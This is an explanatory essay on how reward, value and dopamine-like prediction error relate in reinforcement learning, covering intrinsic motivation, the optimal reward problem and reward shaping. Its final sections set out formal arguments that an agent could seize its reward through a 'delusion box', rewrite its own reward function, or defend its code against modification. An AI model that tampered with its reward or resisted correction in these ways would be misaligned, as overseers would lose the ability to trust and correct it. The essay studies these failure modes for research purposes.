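# Learned Reward as an Agent's Internal Dopamine, and How Reward Can Move from the Environment into the Agent

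## What reward, value and dopamine are, and what it would mean for reward to move inside the agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program or a robot, learns by trial and error to act in ways that collect as much reward as possible. In the standard formulation, reward is a number that the agent receives from the environment after each action. A chess program, for example, might receive 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and it does not set that rule. Animals also learn from reward, but their own nervous systems have to produce the signal from what they sense. Cells that release the chemical dopamine take part in this process. Several researchers have therefore asked whether an artificial agent could also produce its own reward.

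Jordan Ott's *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019) uses football as an example of reward that comes from within a person. Nothing in human anatomy suggests that a ball crossing a line should cause joy, yet millions of people feel intense reward, or the lack of it, when this happens in a match. Ott distinguishes such "high level" rewards from low-level ones that people have little control over, like the taste of food, the refreshment of water and the pain of a hot pan. Ott thinks high-level rewards arise entirely within the person, who has some power to shape them, and wants artificial agents to have the same capacity. Designers would still expose an agent to external stimuli, but the agent would decide how rewarding each one is. Ott argues that an external reward fixes the value of a stimulus in advance, and that an agent unable to revise it may become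 worse at building causal models of the world. Ott's position paper offers no experiment to support this conjecture. Evaluating it also requires specifying what "reward" means, because psychologists, neuroscientists and programmers use the word for different things.

### Reward, value and prediction error

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The reward signal, r, is a number that measures how good the agent's last step was. Value, V, is the total future reward the agent expects from a situation. A situation can give no reward and still have a high value because a rewarding one regularly follows it. Many learning agents choose actions by value because a policy based only on the next r would miss rewards that take more than one step to reach.

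Nobody gives the agent its values. It has to estimate them from experience, and a common method is to compare each estimate with the one that comes just after it:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here δ is the prediction error, V(now) is what the agent expected before the step, r is the reward it then received, and V(next) is what it expects from its new situation. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. When δ is positive, the step went better than expected, and the agent raises V(now) by a fraction of δ called the step size. When δ is negative, the agent lowers V(now) in the same way.

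A small example shows what this rule does over time. A light comes on, and a reward of 1 always follows it. The step size is 0.5, γ is 1, and all values start at 0. The light comes on at unpredictable moments, so the value of the time before it stays at 0. On the first trial the light produces no error, because its value is still 0. The reward then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the agent raises the value of the light to 0.5. On the second trial the light produces an error of 0.5, and the error at the reward falls to 0.5. The first four trials run as follows.

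| Trial | Value of the light at the start | δ when the light comes on | δ when the reward arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The reward is the same on every trial. The two errors in each row add up to 1, and learning only moves the error from the reward to the light. After long training, if the reward does not come, the error at the moment it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

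Dopamine neurons, most of which sit in two clusters in the midbrain, release dopamine over wide areas of the brain. Researchers compare them with δ because of how many of these neurons behave in recordings from monkeys. They fire in a burst at an unexpected reward, but once a cue predicts the reward, they fire at the cue instead. If the predicted reward does not arrive, their firing drops below its resting rate.

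If the comparison holds, dopamine corresponds to δ, and r is only one of the inputs used to compute it. An ordinary learning agent of the kind just described already computes δ itself from a reward that comes from elsewhere, so in that sense it has an internal dopamine-like signal without having its own reward. Ott reports the prediction-error finding and adds that the purpose of dopamine remains highly contested, but then writes of "rewards from dopamine" that shape learning in other parts of the brain, which conflates r with δ. The proposal that agents should assign their own rewards concerns r, or more exactly the reward function, which computes r from what the agent observes or does.

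### Reward events, reward signals and learned reward

In everyday speech, a reward is a thing, such as a biscuit or a prize. Scholarpedia's *Reward* defines rewards as objects, events, situations or activities that acquire positive motivational properties from processes inside the brain. By this definition, a biscuit has no such properties without an animal's brain. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues cite the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz, who describes rewards as "objects or events that make us come back for more" and reserves the term "reward signal" for what reward neurons in the brain produce. By this usage, the r in reinforcement learning is a reward signal, so calling it a reward is inaccurate. The algorithms require only a number, whatever its source or meaning.

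A reward signal can depend on the animal's internal state as well as on the external event. For example, how strongly a plate of food motivates an animal depends on how sated the animal is. A signal can also arise without any external object, for instance from a memory. There may be no single place in the brain where r is found. The number in the equation is probably best read as a summary of many neural signals that bear on how good or bad things are.

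Psychologists also distinguish between primary and secondary rewards. Primary rewards work through built-in mechanisms that evolved because they helped animals reproduce. Secondary rewards become rewarding during an animal's life because they predict primary ones. For example, an animal will work to turn on a light that has often preceded food. According to Singh and colleagues, r in the equation corresponds to primary reward, and the value function, the set of estimates V, is the basis of secondary reward.

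An agent that learns values has not learned its own reward function, even if the secondary reward its value function produces is called "learned reward". The value function V forecasts r, and the agent uses r to correct V's errors. Nothing inside the learning problem corrects r in this way, because r defines the problem. When an agent revises its values, it gets better at pursuing the same goal, whereas a change in the reward function gives it a different goal. The word "critic" can also cause confusion, because in much of the literature the critic is the source of reward and belongs to the environment, while the "adaptive critic" is the part of the agent that estimates values.

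A learned value and an altered reward function lead to different responses once the food stops. Suppose the light in the earlier example has been trained for a long time, so that δ is 1 whenever it comes on, and that from now on nothing follows it. If the response rests on a learned value, the first trial without food brings an error of −1 and halves the light's value to 0.5. The response to the light is then 0.5 on the next trial and 0.25 on the one after, and it continues to fade. Suppose instead that some process had altered the reward function, so that the light itself gave a reward of 1 and the food gave none. The response would then stay at 1 every time the light came on, with or without food. During training, an observer could hardly have told the two agents apart by their response to the light.

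Psychologists used a version of this test on curiosity. Clark Hull's drive theory traced all motivation to bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, either directly or through secondary reinforcement. Exploration did not fit this theory well. Singh and colleagues recount that hungry rats would, under certain conditions, rather explore unfamiliar spaces than eat, and that monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Two observations count against the explanation that exploring was a secondary reinforcer because it had often led to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have experienced the many pairings that secondary reinforcement needs. Also, a secondary reinforcer loses its power unless the pairing is often renewed, but the opportunity to explore stays rewarding without being paired with food again. Singh and colleagues conclude that exploration is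 a primary reward and that it became one through evolution.

The football example is weaker because no comparable result supports it. A goal predicts victory, celebration and the good company of other supporters. If those things are rewarding by nature, the joy at a goal could be a learned value, like the response to the light, and the supporter's reward function need not have changed. To serve Ott's purposes, the joy would have to survive after everything it once predicted has gone. Some supporters of clubs that rarely win may meet this condition, but only if they have also lost the company of other supporters.

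### The environment inside the organism

Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning show two boxes, the agent and the environment. The agent sends actions to the environment, and the environment returns rewards from the critic and states, which describe the current situation. A reader who takes the agent to be an animal and the environment to be its surroundings will conclude that animals get their reward from outside.

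The computer scientists Andrew Barto and Satinder Singh redrew the diagram with colleagues to prevent this reading. The new version appears in Barto and Şimşek's *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* and in Singh, Barto and Chentanez's *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (not the later paper by Singh and Lewis with the same main title). It splits the environment into an external and an internal part. The internal environment turns sensations from the external one into the states and rewards that the agent receives. It also turns the agent's decisions into actions on the outside world, much as muscles carry out a decision to move. A larger box labelled "organism" encloses the agent and the internal environment. The agent in this diagram is therefore only the part of an animal that learns and decides.

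The critic is part of the internal environment. It draws on the senses, the state of the body (such as blood sugar and core temperature), memories and accumulated knowledge. In the redrawn diagram, a pat on the head or a word of praise is a stimulus from outside, which the internal environment converts into a reward signal. Barto and Şimşek conclude that all reward is intrinsic in this model.

They also stress that the redrawing adds structure to the standard framework without changing it. The agent still receives r from something other than itself, and every learning algorithm runs as before. An engineer can put the reward calculation into the same robot as the learning program without changing the mathematics. Ott describes the internal interpretation of stimuli as diametrically opposed to deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks), which is too strong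 as a claim about where the computation happens.

If all reward comes from within, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" must mean something other than inside and outside. For Barto and Şimşek, extrinsic reward comes from a function designed for one problem, such as winning at backgammon or dispatching elevators, and intrinsic reward comes from a function that helps with learning across a wide class of problems. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) makes a similar distinction, following the roboticists Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan. It uses "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for why an agent acts, and "internal" and "external" for where the reward is. Its example is two students who do the same mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for the grade. Their motivations differ, but both students' reward signals arise in their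 own heads.

Singh and colleagues had by then built an agent with this kind of general-purpose reward. It acted in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. The programmers marked changes in light and sound as salient, and each salient event gave the agent an intrinsic reward in proportion to its error in predicting that event. Using the light switch gave a large reward at first. The reward shrank as the agent's predictions improved, and the agent moved on to effects that were harder to produce. The hardest was a cry from the monkey, which came only when the room was dark, the music was on and the bell rang. Producing it from scratch took fourteen steps.

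This agent's learning changed how much reward it received for a given event. The reward function stayed as the programmers had written it, but one of its inputs was the agent's current predictions, much as an animal's response to food depends on satiety. A reward that varies with the learner's state therefore does not prove that the learner has acquired a new reward function.

### Location, origin and control

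Whether reward has moved inside an agent is three separate questions, about location, origin and control. Location is where the reward signal is computed, whether in the code of a game, in the body around the learner or in the learner itself. Origin is what shaped the function that computes it, which may be natural selection, a programmer, a second training process that adjusts the function's parameters, or the agent's own experience. Control is the agent's ability to change the function or its output at will.

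The playroom agent's reward was computed inside the agent by a function that humans designed, and none of the agent's actions could rewrite that function. When a game-playing program is rewarded by its score, the reward comes from outside the program, but humans still designed it and the program still can't rewrite it. Reward can therefore move inside an agent without changing who or what designed it or whether the agent can control it. Origin can also change without giving the agent control, since a second training process could entirely shape a reward function that the agent has no way to alter.

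Reinforcement learning usually treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, even if it is inside the same body. Knowing how something works does not make it part of the agent. An agent may know exactly how its reward is produced and still have to earn it, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. Reward is placed outside the agent's control because it defines the task, and an agent that could set its own reward freely would no longer have a task. This is why Barto, Singh and their colleagues could move the critic into the animal's head and still draw it outside the box marked "agent".

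Hunger illustrates the answers for an animal. The animal's body and brain compute the signal from blood sugar and other inputs, so the location is internal. Evolution shaped the function, because animals that found food rewarding when they were short of it left more offspring. The animal has little control over the function. A person can change its inputs by skipping lunch, or interfere with its workings from outside by taking a drug that suppresses appetite, but nobody can simply decide that gravel will taste good. Learning adds many preferences, such as a liking for the smell of a particular bakery, but much of what it adds is value, which predicts the eating to come.

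The location of reward in animals is therefore settled, and Ott's observation that biological rewards arise within the organism does not by itself give artificial agents anything new to imitate. The open questions are where the reward function comes from and how much control the agent has over it. Ott asks for agents that can assess stimuli and assign "arbitrary" rewards to them, which could be a request about either. If it is about origin, some process of selection or training has to find a good reward function, a task that Singh and colleagues state formally as the search for an optimal reward function. It may instead be about control, but an agent with full control could assign the highest reward to whatever it was already doing, and would then have no reason to do anything else. In a related failure, called wireheading, the agent raises its own reward signal directly instead of doing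 what the signal was meant to track. Football supporters seem to have only a little control of this kind. They can take up the game or drift away from it over some years, but they cannot decide to enjoy a defeat on the evening it happens.

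## Theory of where a reward function comes from

Reinforcement learning theory takes the reward function as given, without specifying where it comes from. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Barto counts this as an advantage because the same algorithms can then be used for many kinds of problem. But the theory therefore offers no basis for judging one reward function better than another, and anyone who wants an agent to acquire its own reward function needs a standard for comparing them. Singh and colleagues proposed one in 2010.

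### The optimal reward problem

An animal inherits a reward function, spends its life learning from it, and leaves more or fewer offspring as a result. Singh and colleagues therefore judge a reward function by how well agents do over a lifetime of learning from it. They define the optimal reward function, r⋆, as follows:

r⋆ = arg max over r ∈ R of 𝔼[F(h)], with E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩

Here A is the agent, including its learning algorithm and all its settings, and R is the set of reward functions that A can represent. E is an environment, and P gives the probability of meeting each environment. ⟨A(r), E⟩ stands for the life of agent A in environment E with reward function r, and h is the record of everything the agent observes and does in that life. The fitness function F turns this record into one number, such as a count of offspring. 𝔼 is the average over environments and over chance events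 within each life, and "arg max" picks the r with the highest average fitness.

F is the outer objective and applies to the agent's life as a whole. The agent never receives F and instead learns step by step from r.

Solving the problem takes two searches, one inside the other. In the inner search, the agent has a fixed reward function r and learns values and a policy for its environment. The outer search picks a candidate r, lets agents live out their lives with it in many environments, averages their fitness, and repeats with another candidate. Testing 1,000 candidates in 200 environments each takes 200,000 lifetimes. Meta-gradient methods reduce this computation by adjusting r while the agent is still learning.

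The inner search can exploit regularities that hold within one life, while the outer search can exploit those that hold across lives. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, food was always in boxes, but the location of the boxes varied between environments. The best reward function encouraged opening boxes, and each agent learned where its boxes were. The agent's body and its limits as a learner also stay the same across environments, so r⋆ can depend on them too.

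An r⋆ that is best on average may be poor in a particular environment, and the equation guarantees nothing about environments that P doesn't include. For example, a taste for sugar probably helped people when sugar was scarce, but it helps them less now that sugar is plentiful.

### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

Singh and colleagues require R to include the reward function that most directly translates fitness into reward. If F counts offspring, this function gives 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. Since R includes this function, the best function in R can never do worse than it on average. The interesting cases are those where another reward function does better.

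Singh and colleagues cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent that understood its world completely would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants. Real animals lack this understanding, and few live long enough to learn what to eat from births alone. Evolution can therefore do better by also making intermediate steps, such as eating and sex, attractive in themselves.

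In one simulation, a bird lives in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. The bird can see the worm only when they are on the same square. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans with a learned model that assumes the current observation contains everything relevant, so the model ignores where the bird has just looked. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

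With the fitness-based reward, the bird ate about 1 worm on average. Its model predicted food where it had found food before, and it got stuck. An agent that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward function in the search was

r = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action it last took two steps ago earns half of the bonus in the second term, and one it last took 100 steps ago earns 99% of it. Birds with this reward function ate about 409 worms. They ate far more food than birds that got reward for food alone, although most of their reward had nothing to do with food.

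The researchers chose the form of the bonus because they expected systematic exploration to help, so the search only had to find the right balance between two terms. The fitness-based reward also did badly partly because this planner never explores on its own, and a bird that remembered where it had looked might not need the bonus. Singh and colleagues accept that the result depends on the agent's limitations, and they regard compensating for such limitations as a major function of intrinsic reward. r⋆ is therefore specific to a particular kind of agent, and an engineer who copied an animal's reward function into a machine with different limitations would have no guarantee that it would work well.

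The same search set the weights for food and for novelty, and the learner received only their sum. Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp computational feature separates extrinsic from intrinsic reward. Rewarded behaviours differ in how directly they bear on fitness. Sex is more directly connected to reproductive success than childhood play is, but even sex only predicts that success, so in a strict sense all primary reward is intrinsic. Extrinsic reward is usually defined as the reward that defines the task. In the optimal reward problem, F defines the task and the agent learns from a separate reward. The two are the same only in a special case, as when engineers train a program directly on its game score.

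### Adding reward without changing the best policy

Rewarding intermediate steps can go wrong. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and at one stage rewarded it for moving towards the goal without penalising it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), worked out what kind of extra reward avoids this. A designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives each situation a number, for example a higher number nearer the goal. The agent then learns from

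r′ = r + γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

Moving to a situation with a higher potential usually brings a bonus, and moving back brings a penalty. Suppose the potential Φ is 0 at the start and 10 one step closer to the goal, and γ is 0.9. The step forward adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The step back adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is discounted to −9 because it comes one step later, so the round trip adds 0 in total.

The same cancellation happens on any route. The agent gains each situation's potential when it arrives and loses the same discounted amount when it leaves, so only the potentials at the two ends of the route remain. Over T steps the extra reward adds up to γ^T Φ(end) − Φ(start). The first term vanishes if the potential is zero wherever a task ends, or if the task goes on forever with γ below 1 and Φ within fixed bounds. The remaining term, −Φ(start), doesn't depend on what the agent does, so every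 policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any bonus without this form changes the best policy for some environment and some original reward.

Potential-based shaping is closer to a learned value than to a new reward function. The prediction error with the shaped reward is

δ = r + γ[V(next) + Φ(next)] − [V(now) + Φ(now)]

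This is the ordinary prediction error of an agent whose values are V + Φ. Giving a learner the bonus therefore has the same effect as using Φ as its first guess at the values, as Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003. Experience corrects the guess, and the influence of Φ fades.

Because of this fading, Singh and colleagues consider shaping a poor model of curiosity, which lasts as long as an animal's other primary rewards. Shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged, and a limited agent may never reach that policy. Shaping can speed up learning in a short-lived agent, but the bird in the corridors needed a reward function that permanently changed what it was trying to do. With shaping, its planner would still have computed the same faulty plan.

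### What sets the outer objective

A process can find a reward function only if something ranks the candidates. In the optimal reward problem, the fitness function F ranks them, which raises the question of where F comes from. If the agent also adjusts F, it needs a further measure to rank the candidates for F, and so on. A finite agent cannot contain an endless series of measures, so the series must either loop back on itself or stop at a measure that the agent does not adjust.

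For animals, the series stops with evolution. Nobody assigned fitness to animals as a goal, and what determines it are causes such as climate and predators, which involve no further objective. In a computer simulation, though, a person has to write the fitness function F. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, F counted food eaten as a stand-in for offspring, so their simulated evolution ultimately selected for a score that a designer had chosen.

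A designer's score, which may be as simple as a win at chess, also ends the series as far as the agent is concerned. The designer's reasons for choosing the score have their own history, but the agent can learn without access to it. The weakness of such a score is that a thorough search will optimize it exactly as written. If the designer forgot to include something, nothing steers the search toward a reward function that protects it.

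Bodily set points, such as a normal temperature or blood-sugar level, seem more self-sufficient because the organism can check them without an outside judge. They clearly affect motivation. Barto describes a 1971 experiment in which Mollenauer trained hungry rats to run along an alley for food, then tested some of them when they were no longer hungry. These rats immediately ran more slowly, before they could have learned that the food was now less rewarding. But set points cannot be an animal's whole reward function. Singh and colleagues note that animals eagerly eat food with no apparent benefit to their bodies, and that they prefer some foods to others even when they aren't hungry. The levels of the set points also have to come from somewhere, just as someone has to choose the temperature a thermostat maintains.

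Other people's approval is a promising source of rewards that change within a lifetime, since different groups approve of different things. But approval can guide only an agent that already finds it rewarding or has learned to expect something rewarding from it. If the members of a group all adjust their rewards to one another's approval, the explanation of where those rewards come from becomes circular, and the group could settle on almost any convention.

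Consistency is the only candidate source of a reward function that lies wholly inside the agent. An agent might reject a reward function that conflicts with its other preferences, for instance if together they would make it prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. But this test leaves far too many reward functions, including one that gives 0 to everything and one that rewards only counting floor tiles. Consistency can therefore help an agent revise its existing preferences, but it can't supply the first ones.

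The regress therefore rules out an agent whose reward function has no outside source. An agent could still compute its own reward signal and adjust its own reward function during its life, using an internal criterion supplied by evolution or a designer. Similarly, a person can teach themselves to like olives even though the desires that led them to try have an earlier source. The regress is about where a reward function originates, and it leaves open whether the function is located in the agent or the environment. It also matters for control, because an agent that could rewrite even its last criterion would have no standard left for judging whether a change was an improvement.

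*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that current AI agents generally stop updating their rewards after training, while the human brain keeps revising how important each reward is. Part of this revision could be a change in value or bodily state rather than in the reward function. The paper also notes that researchers can compare two AI agents by giving them the same reward, but cannot measure a person's internal reward to compare it with a machine's. If each agent has its own reward function, comparing agents therefore requires a measure outside all of them, like F in the optimal reward problem.

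### What to fix and what to let learn

Recent proposals differ mainly in which part of the reward system they treat as fixed. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, treats the reward function as fixed. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his view, which divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the brain, and has learned nothing at birth. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies the rewards that train the learning subsystem. In his *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from this innate reward function.

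In the terms of the optimal reward problem, Byrnes assigns the reward function to evolution and everything else to the inner search. His argument synthesizes other people's neuroscience and depends heavily on the word "indirectly". A real test would have to specify the innate drives and show how a desire for justice grows out of them. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes complains that researchers who connect neuroscience with AI study how reward trains the rest of the brain, but almost none study the reward function itself. One reader replied in the comments that a very capable learner optimizing any single number tends towards extreme solutions, so no reward function would be stable by itself, however clever its design. The objection applies equally to F, because the outer search also optimizes a single number.

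Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) draws a similar line for an artificial agent. LeCun writes of cost, which is reward with its sign reversed. His proposed agent has a hardwired intrinsic cost, comparable to pain and hunger, and a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic cost. The critic is a value function, so the agent learns what to expect while its basic drives stay the same. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be unchangeable because he fears that the agent's behaviour could otherwise drift in harmful directions. However, another module, the configurator, allows some self-regulation by changing the weights of the separate cost terms to suit the task. An agent that could set the weight of hunger to zero would have considerable control over its own reward, so the limits on the configurator matter a great deal. The paper argues for this design but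 does not test it.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that reward should come from the consequences of an agent's actions, rather than from a person's judgement of an action before anyone has seen its results. A health agent, for example, could get its reward from measurements of whether its user sleeps better. The reward function can be internal even though these measurements are external. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine many measurements into one reward signal, and that the user's feedback could adjust the network. Sutton shares ideas from the paper in a talk presented in Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). Silver now has a company, Ineffable Intelligence, that pursues this approach, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

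This is again a nested search, with the user's satisfaction in place of F. Silver and Sutton see the reward function's flexibility as a safeguard, because people who notice harmful effects can correct the function before the damage grows. But mistaken feedback can also make the function worse, and people can't tell from a measurement alone whether the result was worth having. Better sleep figures would be a poor reward if the agent got them by persuading its user to give up evenings with friends. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a reply to Silver and Sutton, agrees that agents need signals based on what actually happened but argues that they neglect how much people learn from one another through language. A friend can explain what was wrong with an action, which a single number can't do.

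Ott wants the least to be fixed. His later *Giving Up Control* (2020) treats each neuron in a network as a separate learning agent with its own interests and reports that the neurons could cooperate on tasks. It repeats his call for internal rewards, this time so that the agent would not have to maximise the designated reward directly. The bird in the corridors already meets this condition, since it never maximised the number of worms directly, but it had no influence over its reward function. Ott's proposal lacks an F, or any other criterion for deciding which reward a stimulus should get.

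The most direct attempt to do without a shared outer objective is a research agenda of September 2026. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether agents that each follow their own intrinsic reward could develop specialised roles and adapt together, somewhat as cells do in a body. One such reward is empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over what happens next:

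empowerment(s) = max over p(a|s) of [H(S′|s) − H(S′|A, s)]

Here s is the current situation, A is the action, S′ is the next situation, and p(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in situation s. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when many different outcomes are possible, and the second is small when the agent's action determines which one occurs. In the middle of a grid with four reliable moves, empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If the moves had random results, it would be 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

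An agent with this reward could spend all its time flipping a switch with many settings. Two agents could satisfy it by sending each other random messages and giving predictable replies, while achieving nothing else. Other intrinsic rewards have similar problems. For instance, an agent rewarded for prediction error may stare at random noise. Belikov suspects that no change to the agent can remove the problem, and looks for a solution in the environment instead. The environment eventually forces even people addicted to video games to stop, because they run out of resources.

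Belikov therefore proposes a world of predators and prey in which every action uses energy. Low energy makes actions weaker and less predictable, which lowers empowerment. Food gives no reward of its own, but it restores energy, so an agent that maximises empowerment over a long period would have a reason to eat. This reverses Hull's drive theory, in which exploration got its appeal from hunger, because here food gets its appeal from the control it makes possible. An agent might also chase prey simply because prey reacts to it, so Belikov would check for this by removing the effect of energy on actions. He outlines two further experiments, one with a network of modules that have separate rewards but no reward for the network as a whole, and one with a two-level agent that learns to move by exploring before it learns to set itself goals.

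Belikov reports no results for any of the three experiments. If the first worked, it would show that a regular drive to eat can arise without a reward for eating, but not that reward can arise without an outside origin. A researcher would still have chosen the empowerment formula, the energy costs and the measures of success, which include average energy and time spent on toys. Belikov also grants that an agent can exhaust a fixed intrinsic objective and then repeat a few behaviours indefinitely. One of the remedies he mentions is a learned objective that changes as old behaviours become common. An agent with such an objective would have a learned reward function, but someone or something would still have to supply the rule for changing it.

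## Formal arguments about an agent that can set its own reward

An agent that controls its own learning could interfere with the equation δ = r + γV(next) − V(now) in two places, with very different effects on what it learns. It could set the reward, r, and let the rest of the calculation run as usual, or it could override the calculation by setting the prediction error, δ, directly.

### Control of the reward and control of the error

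Suppose an agent stays in one situation and fixes its reward at 10 per step, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1. Its value estimate starts at 0, so the first error is 10 and the estimate rises to 1. The next error is 10 + 0.9 − 1 = 9.9. The estimate keeps climbing towards 100, the discounted total of 10 per step. At 100 the error is 10 + 90 − 100 = 0, and learning stops because the agent correctly predicts the reward it gives itself. To hold the error at 1 by setting its own reward, the agent would have to keep raising that reward forever.

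Now suppose the agent can hold the error itself at 1 or more. Each visit to the situation raises the situation's estimated value by at least 0.1, so 1,000 visits add at least 100. The estimate keeps rising with each visit and no longer predicts anything, because the agent has disabled the comparison that would bring the error back to 0.

An ordinary learning agent chooses actions by value, so it has no reason to seek a high error. But if an action happens to produce a positive error every time, the situations leading to that action keep gaining value, and the agent keeps returning to them.

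The neuroscientist A. David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), proposed that addictive drugs work in this way. Cocaine raises dopamine by its chemical action, whether or not the user expected the drug. If dopamine carries δ, the drug adds something to the error that learning cannot cancel. Leaving out how Redish handles delays, the error on taking the drug is

δ = max(r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D)

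where D is the size of the dopamine surge. However high V(now) becomes, the error never falls below D. In Redish's simulations the drug gave an ordinary reward of 1 and a surge of only 0.025. The ordinary reward accounts for early use, and the surge slowly makes the use compulsive. With a step size of 0.1, each dose would add at least 0.0025 to the value of the situation before it, so 1,000 doses would add at least 2.5.

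Redish's simulated agent would still give up the drug for a large enough alternative, but the alternative had to be larger the more often it had taken the drug. As costs rose, its drug use fell less steeply than its pursuit of natural rewards. Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a brain grow without limit, because the body compensates for repeated doses, so he ran a version in which each dose made dopamine 1% less effective. The values stayed finite and the agent behaved similarly.

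Redish's model predicts that cocaine would not show blocking. In blocking, an animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone later presented with the light, because the food no longer produces a prediction error. Redish reasoned that cocaine would produce a positive error every time, so the tone would gain value too. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this prediction in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* and found that blocking occurred with cocaine as well.

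This result counts against the model, though how strongly depends on D. If the surge were as small as the one in the simulations, the tone would gain so little value over a short experiment that the outcome could look like blocking. However, Redish cites an experiment by Phillips and colleagues in which dopamine rose in trained rats both at a signal for cocaine and at the cocaine itself, as the model predicts. Perhaps the drug keeps raising dopamine, but the brain does not treat the whole rise as an error to learn from.

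### The delusion box

Redish's agent never decides to corrupt its learning. Formal work on wireheading is mostly about whether a capable planner would decide to take control of its reward, much as rats in an experiment pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with another. Because the agent receives its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, as part of its observations, it can program the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step.

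At first the agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, even if a world without a box would give the full reward every time. Using the box is therefore better as soon as

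P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If the intended task brings an average reward r̄ of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If r̄ is 0.9, it will do so by the time it is about 91% sure. Doing well at the intended task therefore postpones the switch, but for any r̄ below 1, the agent will still switch once it is confident enough that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau apply the same test to agents with other aims. A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is defined by its observations, uses the box to feed itself observations that indicate success. A prediction-seeking agent, which aims to predict its observations, uses it to feed itself a predictable sequence. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which aims to learn about its environment, has a reason to avoid the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

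The agents in this argument are idealised planners modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and would need unlimited computing power. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to consider the box a real option. The conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that the agent's aim is the reward reaching its senses. The knowledge-seeking agent, with the same planning ability and access to the same box, does not use the box consistently.

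Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's program. In their simplified case, the only possible replacement is a program that always receives a reward of 0. The best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code, because it can keep receiving reward only while its code survives. They compare using the delusion box to taking drugs, except that this agent, unlike a human user, keeps its ability to reason and take in information. It might therefore still actively defend itself after losing all interest in its original task.

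### One offer, three agents

The delusion box changes the input to a reward function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents that can rewrite the function itself. In their model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the reward function it will have at the next step. Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. It can make its reward function return 1 forever by typing a command instead of a move.

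Whether an agent would change its own reward function depends on how it evaluates the future. Consider a robot that receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends cleaning, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Someone offers it a new reward function that gives 10 at every step, whatever happens. Accepting takes no time, but afterwards the robot will have no reason to clean and will stop.

One kind of robot judges the future by the reward it will then receive, so accepting the offer is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 to it and refusing is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Another kind judges the future by its present reward function, which gives nothing for idleness, so accepting is worth 0 and refusing is worth 10. A third kind learns only from actions it has tried and makes no forecast. It has learned that cleaning is worth 10, and its estimate for the untried offer is still the starting value, which is 0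 in this example.

| How the robot evaluates the offer | Accept | Refuse | Direct reason to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the reward it will then receive | 100 | 10 | Yes |
| By its present reward function | 0 | 10 | No |
| By the results of actions it has tried | 0 (never tried) | 10 | No |

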